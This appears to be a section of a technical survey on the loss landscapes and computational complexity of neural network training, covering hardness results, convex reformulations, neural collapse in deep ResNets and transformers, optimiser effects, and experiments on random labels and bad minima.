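Ye (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses*, asks whether the test becomes easy when there are few weights. For piecewise-affine functions of p variables, enumeration takes polynomial time when p is fixed, but the exponent of the input size grows with p. Ye proves that the problem is W[1]-hard in p, which is strong evidence that no algorithm can keep the exponent constant. The same holds for the training losses of some small ReLU convolutional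 networks, where p is the number of trainable weights. These results concern testing a given point. Finding some local minimum could be easier, because an algorithm can choose where to stop.

### Convex problems that are hard to solve

Every local minimum of a convex problem is global, but solving the problem also requires an efficient way to tell whether a candidate satisfies the constraints. Copositive matrices form a convex set, because if zᵀAz and zᵀBz are nonnegative for every z ≥ 0, so is any weighted average of the two. But testing whether a matrix is copositive is the coNP-complete problem from the previous section.

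Linear optimisation over the completely positive matrices, which are sums of matrices zzᵀ with z ≥ 0, can express NP-hard problems. Let A be the matrix of a graph, with a 1 for every pair of connected points and 0 elsewhere. Motzkin and Straus showed in 1965 that the largest value of zᵀAz over non-negative z with entries summing to 1 is 1 − 1/ω, where ω is the size of the largest group of mutually connected points. For a triangle, z = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) gives ⅔. Replacing zzᵀ by a completely positive matrix Z whose entries sum to 1 makes the objective linear in Z without changing its best value. The resulting problem is convex, but it is still NP-hard because solving it gives ω, and all of the difficulty is now in the constraint that Z is completely positive.

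Prakhya and Yurtsever (2026), in *Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely Positive Lifting*, apply this method to deep linear networks with squared loss:

1. They replace the network by a product UVᵀ of inner width r, the smallest width in the network, and stack U and V to form W, a symmetric matrix of rank at most r with no negative eigenvalues.
2. They replace the rank limit by a second matrix W′ with trace r and eigenvalues between 0 and 1, and require the entrywise product of W and I − W′ to sum to zero. This forces W to have rank at most r.
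3. They collect W, W′ and I − W′ in a vector z and replace zzᵀ by a matrix from a generalised completely positive set, in which the three blocks of z must have no negative eigenvalues.

The resulting problem is convex and has the same minimum as the training problem. Its size depends only on the input and output dimensions, not on the depth or the number of examples. For the 2×2 target diag(3, 1), the lifted matrix has 49 rows.

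Rewriting training as a convex problem does not make it any easier, because optimisation over the resulting sets is intractable in general. The linear network case is tractable only because the singular value decomposition solves it. A solution to the convex problem may not even correspond to a network of the right width. For example, if the target is the 2×2 identity and a linear network has one hidden unit, diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) are both optimal. Their average is also optimal for the convex problem, but it has rank 2, so the network cannot represent it. In the convex program for ReLU networks, the constraints are easy to check, but the number of variables makes the problem hard.

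### A benign landscape with targets that are hard to learn

Most landscape guarantees for nonlinear networks require a width of about N, where fitting the data exactly is not NP-hard. The tree tensor networks of Furman and colleagues are a stronger test because they combine a landscape guarantee with targets that gradient descent cannot learn efficiently.

In a tree-shaped network, each node holds a trainable map that is linear in each of its inputs separately, such as (x, y) ↦ xy. The leaves receive the inputs, and every other node combines its children's output vectors. If the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) stand for the bits 0 and 1, one node can compute the AND, OR or XOR of two bits. The networks can therefore represent every logical formula that uses each variable once, including the parity of any subset of n bits.

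Michael Kearns proved in 1993 that no method can efficiently learn an unknown parity from data averages of limited precision. Different parities are uncorrelated, so each average can rule out only a few of the 2ⁿ candidates. Gradients of the loss are such averages. Solving linear equations over bits avoids this difficulty and finds the parity quickly from noiseless examples.

Furman and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to check their guarantee that a local minimum is global if it has the smallest norm of any parameters that compute the same function. The guarantee needs four assumptions, and bad local minima can appear if any one of them is dropped.

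- **Smallest norm.** They construct a bad local minimum in a network with three leaves whose weights are larger than necessary. A path along which the loss never rises still leads out of it.
- **A target that the network can represent.** The tensor version of diag(3, 1) shows what goes wrong otherwise. Let the target have entries 3 at position (1,1,1) and 1 at (2,2,2), and let the network be a product of three vectors u⊗v⊗w. At u = v = w = (0, 1) the loss is 4.5, and the global minimum is 0.5. Changing the first entry of each vector to t raises the loss by about 1.5t² and gains only 3t³, so the point is a bad local minimum. With two vectors, the gain would be of order t² and would win.
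- **Squared loss.** Narrow linear networks are a special case of the model, and they can have bad minima under other convex losses.
- **A tree.** Tensor networks arranged in a ring can have bad local minima even with many more weights than the target requires.

The condition on the norm is less restrictive than it looks, because gradient flow that starts at a smallest-norm point passes only through smallest-norm points. Weight decay also moves the weights towards such points, but the theorem covers only the loss without a penalty. With three or more nodes, weight decay makes the origin a local minimum, as in deep linear networks.

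Saddles slow training down. Every critical point that is not a global minimum has some node whose weight tensor does not have full rank, so the network uses only part of its capacity. To leave such a point along the path in the proof, all N₀ nodes of a connected rank-deficient part must change together, and the loss falls only in proportion to the distance raised to the power N₀. For the parity of 32 bits, the loss within a distance of 0.1 of the half-learned saddle can fall by at most a constant times 10⁻¹⁷. The theorem excludes bad minima for every target of this kind, including those that are hard to learn, so the absence of bad minima cannot by itself explain why training succeeds.

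### Which results depend on unproved assumptions

The reductions behind NP-hardness, ∃ℝ-completeness and W[1]-hardness are theorems, but concluding from them that no efficient algorithm exists also requires an unproved assumption, such as P ≠ NP. Kearns's bound for parity needs no such assumption, because it is a lower bound on the number of averages a method must request.

Some sharper bounds rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that deciding whether a logical formula with three variables per clause can be true takes time exponential in the number of variables. *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* (2021) shows, under this hypothesis, that training a single ReLU takes time at least N to a power proportional to d, which matches the running time of the search algorithm. Froese and Hertrich used the same hypothesis to prove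 a lower bound for exact fitting with four ReLUs.

In October 2026, OpenAI's model refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that takes less than exponential time. OpenAI verified the result in Lean, and Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, confirmed that the Lean statement correctly expresses it, though with a weaker bound that is still below exponential. The premise of both lower bounds is therefore false, but the W[1]-hardness of the same problems is unaffected. The refutation does not make training networks faster in practice, because Szeider calculated that the new algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store.

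Ye's lower bounds rest on a weaker assumption, which the refutation leaves open. The assumption is that the time needed to find k mutually connected points in a graph with N points must grow as N raised to a power proportional to k. A second 2026 result, by Vassilevska Williams and Zamir, lowered the best known exponent but kept it proportional to k. Any training bound whose proof starts from this graph problem and keeps the dimension proportional to k still holds under that assumption.

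## How far do the guarantees reach into ResNets, transformers and networks trained in practice?

Worst-case hardness does not rule out guarantees for the deep nonlinear networks people train on ordinary data. Theorists have found conditions under which a critical point of such a network is globally optimal, but these results assume that training can turn each layer into any function. They have also worked out what the global minima of very deep residual networks and transformers look like. Most other theorems make assumptions that large-scale training violates, so evidence on how close trained networks get to a global minimum comes mainly from experiments.

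### Treating each layer as a free function

Yun and colleagues extended their rank test from deep linear networks to nonlinear ones by letting each layer be any differentiable function that maps zero to zero and grows at most linearly. The loss is the expected squared error over the data distribution. At a critical point, no small change to any layer's function alters the loss to first order.

Suppose the input and every hidden layer are at least as wide as the output. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the network's output with respect to the first layer's output. If the function computed by the later layers is twice differentiable and the smallest singular value of J is at least a fixed ε > 0 everywhere, then every critical point is a global minimum.

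To prove this, let f be the network's function and f* the best possible predictor, which gives the average target for each input. Adding a small function tη to the first layer changes the output by about tJη. Because J has full rank, some η makes Jη equal to f* − f on every input. Adding tη then lowers the loss at the rate E|f − f*|², so the network can be at a stationary point only if f = f*. With linear layers, J is the product of the later weight matrices, and this argument underlies the rank test. If the input is narrower than the output, the proof instead adds the small function to a layer whose input is as wide as the data, and the layers before it must be invertible.

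At least one global minimum always meets these conditions, because the first layer can compute f* and the later layers can copy it. But the conditions are only sufficient, and standard activations tend to violate them. ReLU layers have kinks, and a sigmoid's slope approaches zero for large inputs, so no fixed ε works.

The larger obstacle is that training adjusts a fixed set of weights, which may be unable to produce the change η that lowers the loss. The earlier softplus example illustrates this, although it doesn't meet all the technical conditions. At its bad minimum, the errors (output minus target) at x = −1, 0 and 1 are 1, −2 and 1. If the first layer were a free function, it could raise the hidden units' inputs at x = 0 and lower them at the other two points to reduce the errors. But a softplus unit receives wx + b, and multiplying this by the error at each point and summing gives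 (b − w) − 2b + (b + w) = 0 for any w and b. Every available change is therefore orthogonal to the errors, so training stops.

### What the global minima of very deep residual networks look like

In 2020 Vardan Papyan and colleagues described a pattern they called neural collapse in classifiers trained well past the point of fitting their data. The last-layer features of all examples in a class nearly coincide. The class averages, measured from their common centre, have equal lengths and are separated by the widest equal angles possible, which are 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten. The last layer's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as that class's average.

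Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, prove that this pattern is approximately optimal for deep networks. Their objective is the cross-entropy or squared loss plus weight decay on everything except the biases and the first (embedding) layer. As the number of blocks L grows, all global minima approach neural collapse. (For squared loss without a bias in the last layer, the weight vectors become perpendicular instead.)

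The proof again compares the training problem with a simpler problem that lies below it.

1. Forget the network and treat the last-layer features as free variables, of fixed length because a normalisation layer precedes the last layer. Minimise the loss plus the penalty on the last layer's weights alone. Theorists call this the unconstrained features model, and its global minima are exactly collapsed.
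2. The full objective equals this simpler objective plus the penalty on all the other layers, so it can never be lower than the simpler problem's minimum.
3. A deep residual network can move the features to their optimal positions at almost no cost. To multiply a number by e, for instance, L blocks can each multiply it by 1 + x with x ≈ 1/L. The sum of squared weights is about 0.11 for ten blocks and 0.010 for a hundred.
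4. The minimum of the full objective therefore approaches that of the simpler problem. Any features and last-layer weights that come close to the simpler problem's minimum value must also lie close to one of its minima, so they are nearly collapsed.

In step 3, the construction divides the blocks into N groups, and each group moves a single training example along a smooth path. In a transformer, the attention layers must first gather information from earlier positions in the text, so the embedding and the first block give different contexts separate encodings.

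The excess penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/L, and the objective rises quadratically around the simpler problem's minima, so the distance from collapse shrinks roughly as 1/√L. The constants can be very large. A group of L/N blocks that moves one example a distance a adds about a²N/L to the penalty, so moving all N examples adds about N²a²/L. With 50,000 images, this construction would need billions of blocks to keep that total small. Súkeník and colleagues expect networks that move all the examples at once to do better, but do not prove a sharper bound.

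The theorem assumes that the classes are of equal size and that identical inputs have identical labels. Each block must also contain only one weight matrix outside the attention layers, whereas standard blocks have two. The two-weight problem shows why this matters. When a block with one weight makes a change of size z, the penalty is z², so splitting the change equally among L blocks reduces the total to L(z/L)² = z²/L. When a block makes the change as a product of two weights, the penalty is at least 2|z|, and the minimum total is still 2|z| after splitting. For standard blocks, Súkeník and colleagues therefore need weight decay that shrinks with depth in every layer except the last. They give a dataset on which collapse is not optimal if the decay stays constant.

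The last assumption on the data does not hold for ordinary language-model pretraining, where the same context can have many continuations. The reduction to the simpler problem still holds there, but the optimal features need not be collapsed.

Súkeník and colleagues trained ResNets and transformers with 2 to 34 blocks on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on film reviews, for 5,000 passes through the data. All three measures of collapse improved with depth, at roughly the polynomial rate that the theory suggests. The experiments do not show that these networks had reached global minima. The construction in the proof also needs far more than 34 blocks, so it cannot explain why the trend appears in networks with so few.

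Collapse is therefore necessary for global optimality in the limit of great depth, but not sufficient. A collapsed network can still have last-layer weights of the wrong scale, since only one scale is optimal for a given set of collapsed features and matching last-layer directions. It can also have needlessly large weights in its earlier layers. The theorem can't be used to reject a network of moderate depth either, because it doesn't state how much collapse a given depth requires.

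### A necessary condition that some optimisers violate

One consequence of collapse, that the last layer's class weight vectors sum to zero, can be tested exactly at any depth. For each example, the derivatives of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the class outputs sum to zero. At any critical point of the loss plus weight decay, the last layer's weights are proportional to the gradient of the loss, so they also sum to zero across classes.

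In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) track the size of this sum in about 3,900 training runs and compare two ways of applying weight decay. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and the adaptive method Adam usually add the penalty's gradient to the loss gradient before computing the update, while AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step. For a nine-layer ResNet trained on images of clothing, the size of the sum started at about 1.8 and ended at 0.0002 with SGD, 0.34 with Adam and 5.33 with AdamW.

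AdamW rescales every entry of the gradient to a similar size, which destroys the balance between the one class whose output should rise and all the others, whose outputs should fall, and its separate weight-decay step does not restore that balance. Zhao and colleagues prove that the imbalance settles at a positive value under a simplified version of AdamW. The network trained with AdamW was therefore not at a critical point of the penalised objective, and so not at a global minimum. This did not hurt its predictions, since validation accuracy barely changed when Zhao and colleagues gradually shifted the weight decay from one form to the other.

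### More training examples than weights

Many guarantees for nonlinear networks require a layer with about as many units as there are training examples, N. Networks with far more weights than examples can still fall far short of this width. The image classifiers in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) had 1.2 to 1.7 million weights for 50,000 training images, or 24 to 35 per image, but the fully connected ones had only 512 units per hidden layer, about 1% of N.

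Language-model pretraining reverses the ratio. Each token, a word or part of a word, is a separate prediction, so N is roughly the number of training tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens for open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, small | 7 billion | 5.9 trillion | 840 |
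| Olmo 3, large | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 170 |
| OLMo-2-1B-Exp | 1.5 billion | 210 billion | 140 |
| Apte's largest model | 0.93 billion | 197 billion | 210 |

If Apte's count includes only the weights that act on a given token, the last ratio rises to about 640. His largest model has a width of 1,024, so a layer with N units would be about 190 million times wider.

A network with fewer weights than examples can fit only a negligible set of real-valued targets exactly, so theorems that assume a perfect fit, or a kernel matrix with no zero eigenvalue, cannot apply. Exact fitting is impossible for text anyway, because the same context has different continuations. In *Nothing from Something* (2026), a model with 124 million parameters finished pretraining with a training loss of 2.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the correct next token. The loss alone is not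 enough to determine how much of it comes from the unpredictability of text and how much from failing to reach the global minimum.

Later training stages use less data, but sometimes still at least one token per parameter. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the post-training of the Olmo 3 family used 45 billion tokens. A model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples has far more weights than examples, but its layers are usually still narrower than the theorems require.

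The rank test for linear networks and the polar condition for parallel networks don't depend on the ratio of weights to examples. But the rank test applies only when the layers are linear, and under the polar condition a deep network with shared layers counts as a single subnetwork.

### Weight decay, normalisation and the end of training

The guarantees for parallel networks and the convex programs apply to minimising a loss plus a penalty. Language-model developers usually apply weight decay as a separate step, as in AdamW, and the resulting weights need not minimise any such sum.

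Muon, an optimiser that many developers have adopted since 2025, shows the difference. It averages the gradient matrix over recent steps and replaces the result with a matrix whose non-zero singular values are all 1. For a single weight w, this means moving up or down at a fixed speed. If the loss is ½(w − 3)² and the decay strength is λ = 0.1, the loss plus the penalty 0.05w² has its minimum at about 2.73. Muon pushes w upwards with strength 1 while the decay pulls it back with strength 0.1w, which is 0.3 at w = 3, so w reaches 3 and stays there. If the target is 15 instead, the push and the decay balance at w = 10, while the penalised minimum is at about 13.6. The decay acts like a cap of 1/λ on the weight. Apte proves the matrix version, in which no singular value can stay above 1/λ.

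He proposes multiplying the decay by the ratio of the current learning rate to its peak, so that the decay fades out during training. If the learning rate falls to zero slowly enough and the weights stay bounded, SGD with this rule has the same convergence guarantee as SGD without decay, and Muon keeps its guarantee up to the noise in the gradients. In practice, the learning rate usually stops at a tenth of its peak rather than falling to zero. In his largest experiment, training with this rule reached the same validation loss in about 30% fewer steps.

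Developers also exempt some weights from decay. Both Apte and *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) apply none to the embeddings or the output layer, but the neural collapse theorem requires a penalty on the output layer. The second paper's models also use squared ReLUs, max(t, 0)². The output of such a unit has degree 3 in its weights, so even with one hidden layer an L2 penalty would make the origin a local minimum, as it does in networks with three or more weight matrices.

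Weight decay may help mainly by making optimisation easier. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) finds that the lowest held-out pretraining loss sometimes comes from a decay strength above the usual 0.1. If training reached global minima, stronger decay should not lower this loss, because a penalty cannot lower the training loss at the global minimum, and held-out loss closely tracks training loss when there are many more tokens than weights. The finding therefore suggests that training stops short of global minima.

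Normalisation layers break the theorems in a different way. They rescale the signal to a standard size, so multiplying the weights just before them by a positive number leaves the output unchanged. The network is then no longer positively homogeneous of a positive degree. Halving these weights cuts their L2 penalty to a quarter without changing the loss, and repeating this never reaches a minimum, ignoring the tiny constant that practical normalisation layers add. Olmo 3 has this property because it normalises the queries and keys inside its attention layers (*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, 2026). The theorem of Súkeník and colleagues avoids the problem because skip connections make the output depend on the scale of each block's weights, and the theorem does not penalise the first layer, which feeds directly into a normalisation layer.

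The choice of loss matters less, because most results for nonlinear networks hold for any convex loss, including cross-entropy. But the full classification of critical points in deep linear networks and Wang's theorem for general architectures require squared loss.

Theorems about critical points assume that training has converged, and many proofs about gradient descent use the whole dataset at every step. Language models instead train on small batches and stop after a fixed number of tokens. The model in *Train Once, Answer All* was trained on the first 210 billion tokens of a shuffled dataset of 3.9 trillion. Each batch is a fresh sample, so training reduces something closer to an expected loss over all text than to a sum over N examples. Venturi and colleagues showed that for ReLU networks of any finite width, some data distribution gives such a loss bad valleys.

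### Experiments on random labels

Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of CIFAR-10 with random ones and trained standard image classifiers without changing the settings. A small version of the Inception network reached 100% accuracy on its training data and 9.8% on new images, about what guessing gives. Training took a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. The networks also fitted images made of random noise. On ImageNet, which has about a million images and 1,000 classes, Inception fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

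The result suggests that gradient methods can reach nearly zero loss on these networks even when the labels have no structure. This is broadly consistent with the theorems for very wide networks, which also hold for arbitrary labels, but the networks tested were far narrower than those theorems require. Zhang and colleagues also construct a ReLU network with one hidden layer and only 2N + d weights that can fit any labels on N examples with d inputs. For 50,000 examples with 3,072 inputs, that is about 103,000 weights. The construction shows that a perfect fit exists at this size, but not that training finds it.

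With weight decay, Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted the random labels, but AlexNet did not. AlexNet may have reached a bad minimum, or the global minimum of its penalised objective may not fit the labels.

Later work has used the same experiment to study what networks learn. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) shows that training first on random labels can help or hurt training on new images, and attributes the harm to overspecialised later layers. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that these networks generalise well even though the set of functions they can learn is not simple.

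### Bad minima in a classifier

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019), in *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, looked for bad minima in networks that people might train in practice. They first proved that, for every local minimum of the loss over linear functions of rank at most the network's smallest width, a fully connected ReLU network of any depth has a local minimum with the same outputs on the training data. As in the construction of Yun and colleagues, every unit is active on every example. The proof allows any continuous loss. Goldblum and colleagues remark that it could be extended to convolutional networks, but they don't give the proof.

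They then trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 from several starting points.

| Starting point | Loss after training |
|---|---|
| standard initialisation | 0.006 |
| copy of a trained linear classifier | 1.57 |
| large positive biases | 2.33 |
| random biases between −50 and 50 | 2.32 |
| random biases between −10 and 10, no momentum | 0.22 |

Assigning equal probability to the ten classes gives a loss of 2.30, so two of these networks had learned nothing. The network that started as a linear classifier barely moved. Its gradient was small but not zero, and the smallest estimated eigenvalue of its Hessian was positive. If the curvature stayed the same nearby, the loss could fall by at most about 0.05, so the network was probably near a bad local minimum.

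Standard training avoids these places. Goldblum and colleagues attribute this to good initialisations and stochastic optimisers, which practitioners have refined over time. They also tested the prediction that a network's tangent kernel changes less during training as the network gets wider. The prediction held for some fully connected and simple convolutional networks, but in ResNets the kernel changed more as width increased, apparently because they combine skip connections with batch normalisation.

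### Global minima that generalise badly

Reaching a global minimum of the training loss does not guarantee good predictions. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) first trained networks on randomly labelled copies of the training images, then continued training with the correct labels. The table shows ResNet18's test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training on the correct labels | From a random start | After random labels |
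|---|---|---|
| plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| with an L2 penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| with momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| with altered copies of the images | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| with altered copies and an L2 penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |

Plain SGD fitted all the correct training labels both from random weights and from weights first trained on random labels, but test accuracy was 29 percentage points lower from the second start. On CIFAR-100, the drop was as large as 40 points for some networks. Relative to their size, the weights moved only about a quarter as far after training on random labels as they did from a random start, because a perfect fit was already close by. In networks this flexible, global minima are near almost any starting point, and a theorem that training reaches one of them does not determine the test accuracy.

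An L2 penalty narrows the choice of global minima, but the network that minimises the penalised loss need not have the best test accuracy. When Goldblum and colleagues used a penalty that pulled the size of the weights towards a positive value instead of zero, ResNet18's test accuracy rose from 94.1% to 94.9%.

### A convex head on a frozen language model

The theorems can cover a small network attached to a language model, though not the training of the whole model. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* applies this idea to preference training, which teaches a model to rank the answers people prefer above those they reject. Its method, COALA, has three steps.

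1. Freeze the language model and use its internal features for each text as inputs.
2. Train a ReLU network with one hidden layer on these features by solving the convex program with a sample of activation patterns. After K iterations, the solver's objective is within order 1/K of the program's minimum.
3. Freeze the hidden weights and retrain the output weights on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This is a form of logistic regression, which is convex.

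The guarantee covers only the added network, or head. Step 2 finds the best network that uses the sampled patterns, and step 3 finds the best output weights for the hidden weights from step 2. Because the two steps use different losses, the complete head is not guaranteed to be optimal for ranking preferences. The paper cites Kim and Pilanci for the claim that sampling the patterns worsens the result only slightly, but their proof assumes independent Gaussian inputs, which a language model's features are not. The convergence rate for step 3 applies to accelerated gradient descent, but the published algorithm uses AdamW.

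COALA is nevertheless competitive with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which updates the language model itself. With the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B and a dataset of tutoring conversations, COALA won 40.9% of comparisons against GPT-4's answers, after a correction for length, and DPO won 40.7%. COALA used 17.6% as much computation as DPO. In a blind test on the same dataset, 107 people chose COALA's answers 39.1% of the time and DPO's 28.8%. According to the paper, COALA will probably fall behind full fine-tuning when the frozen features lack the information that separates good answers from bad ones, as with subtle differences in creative writing, or when a task requires deep changes to how the model generates text.
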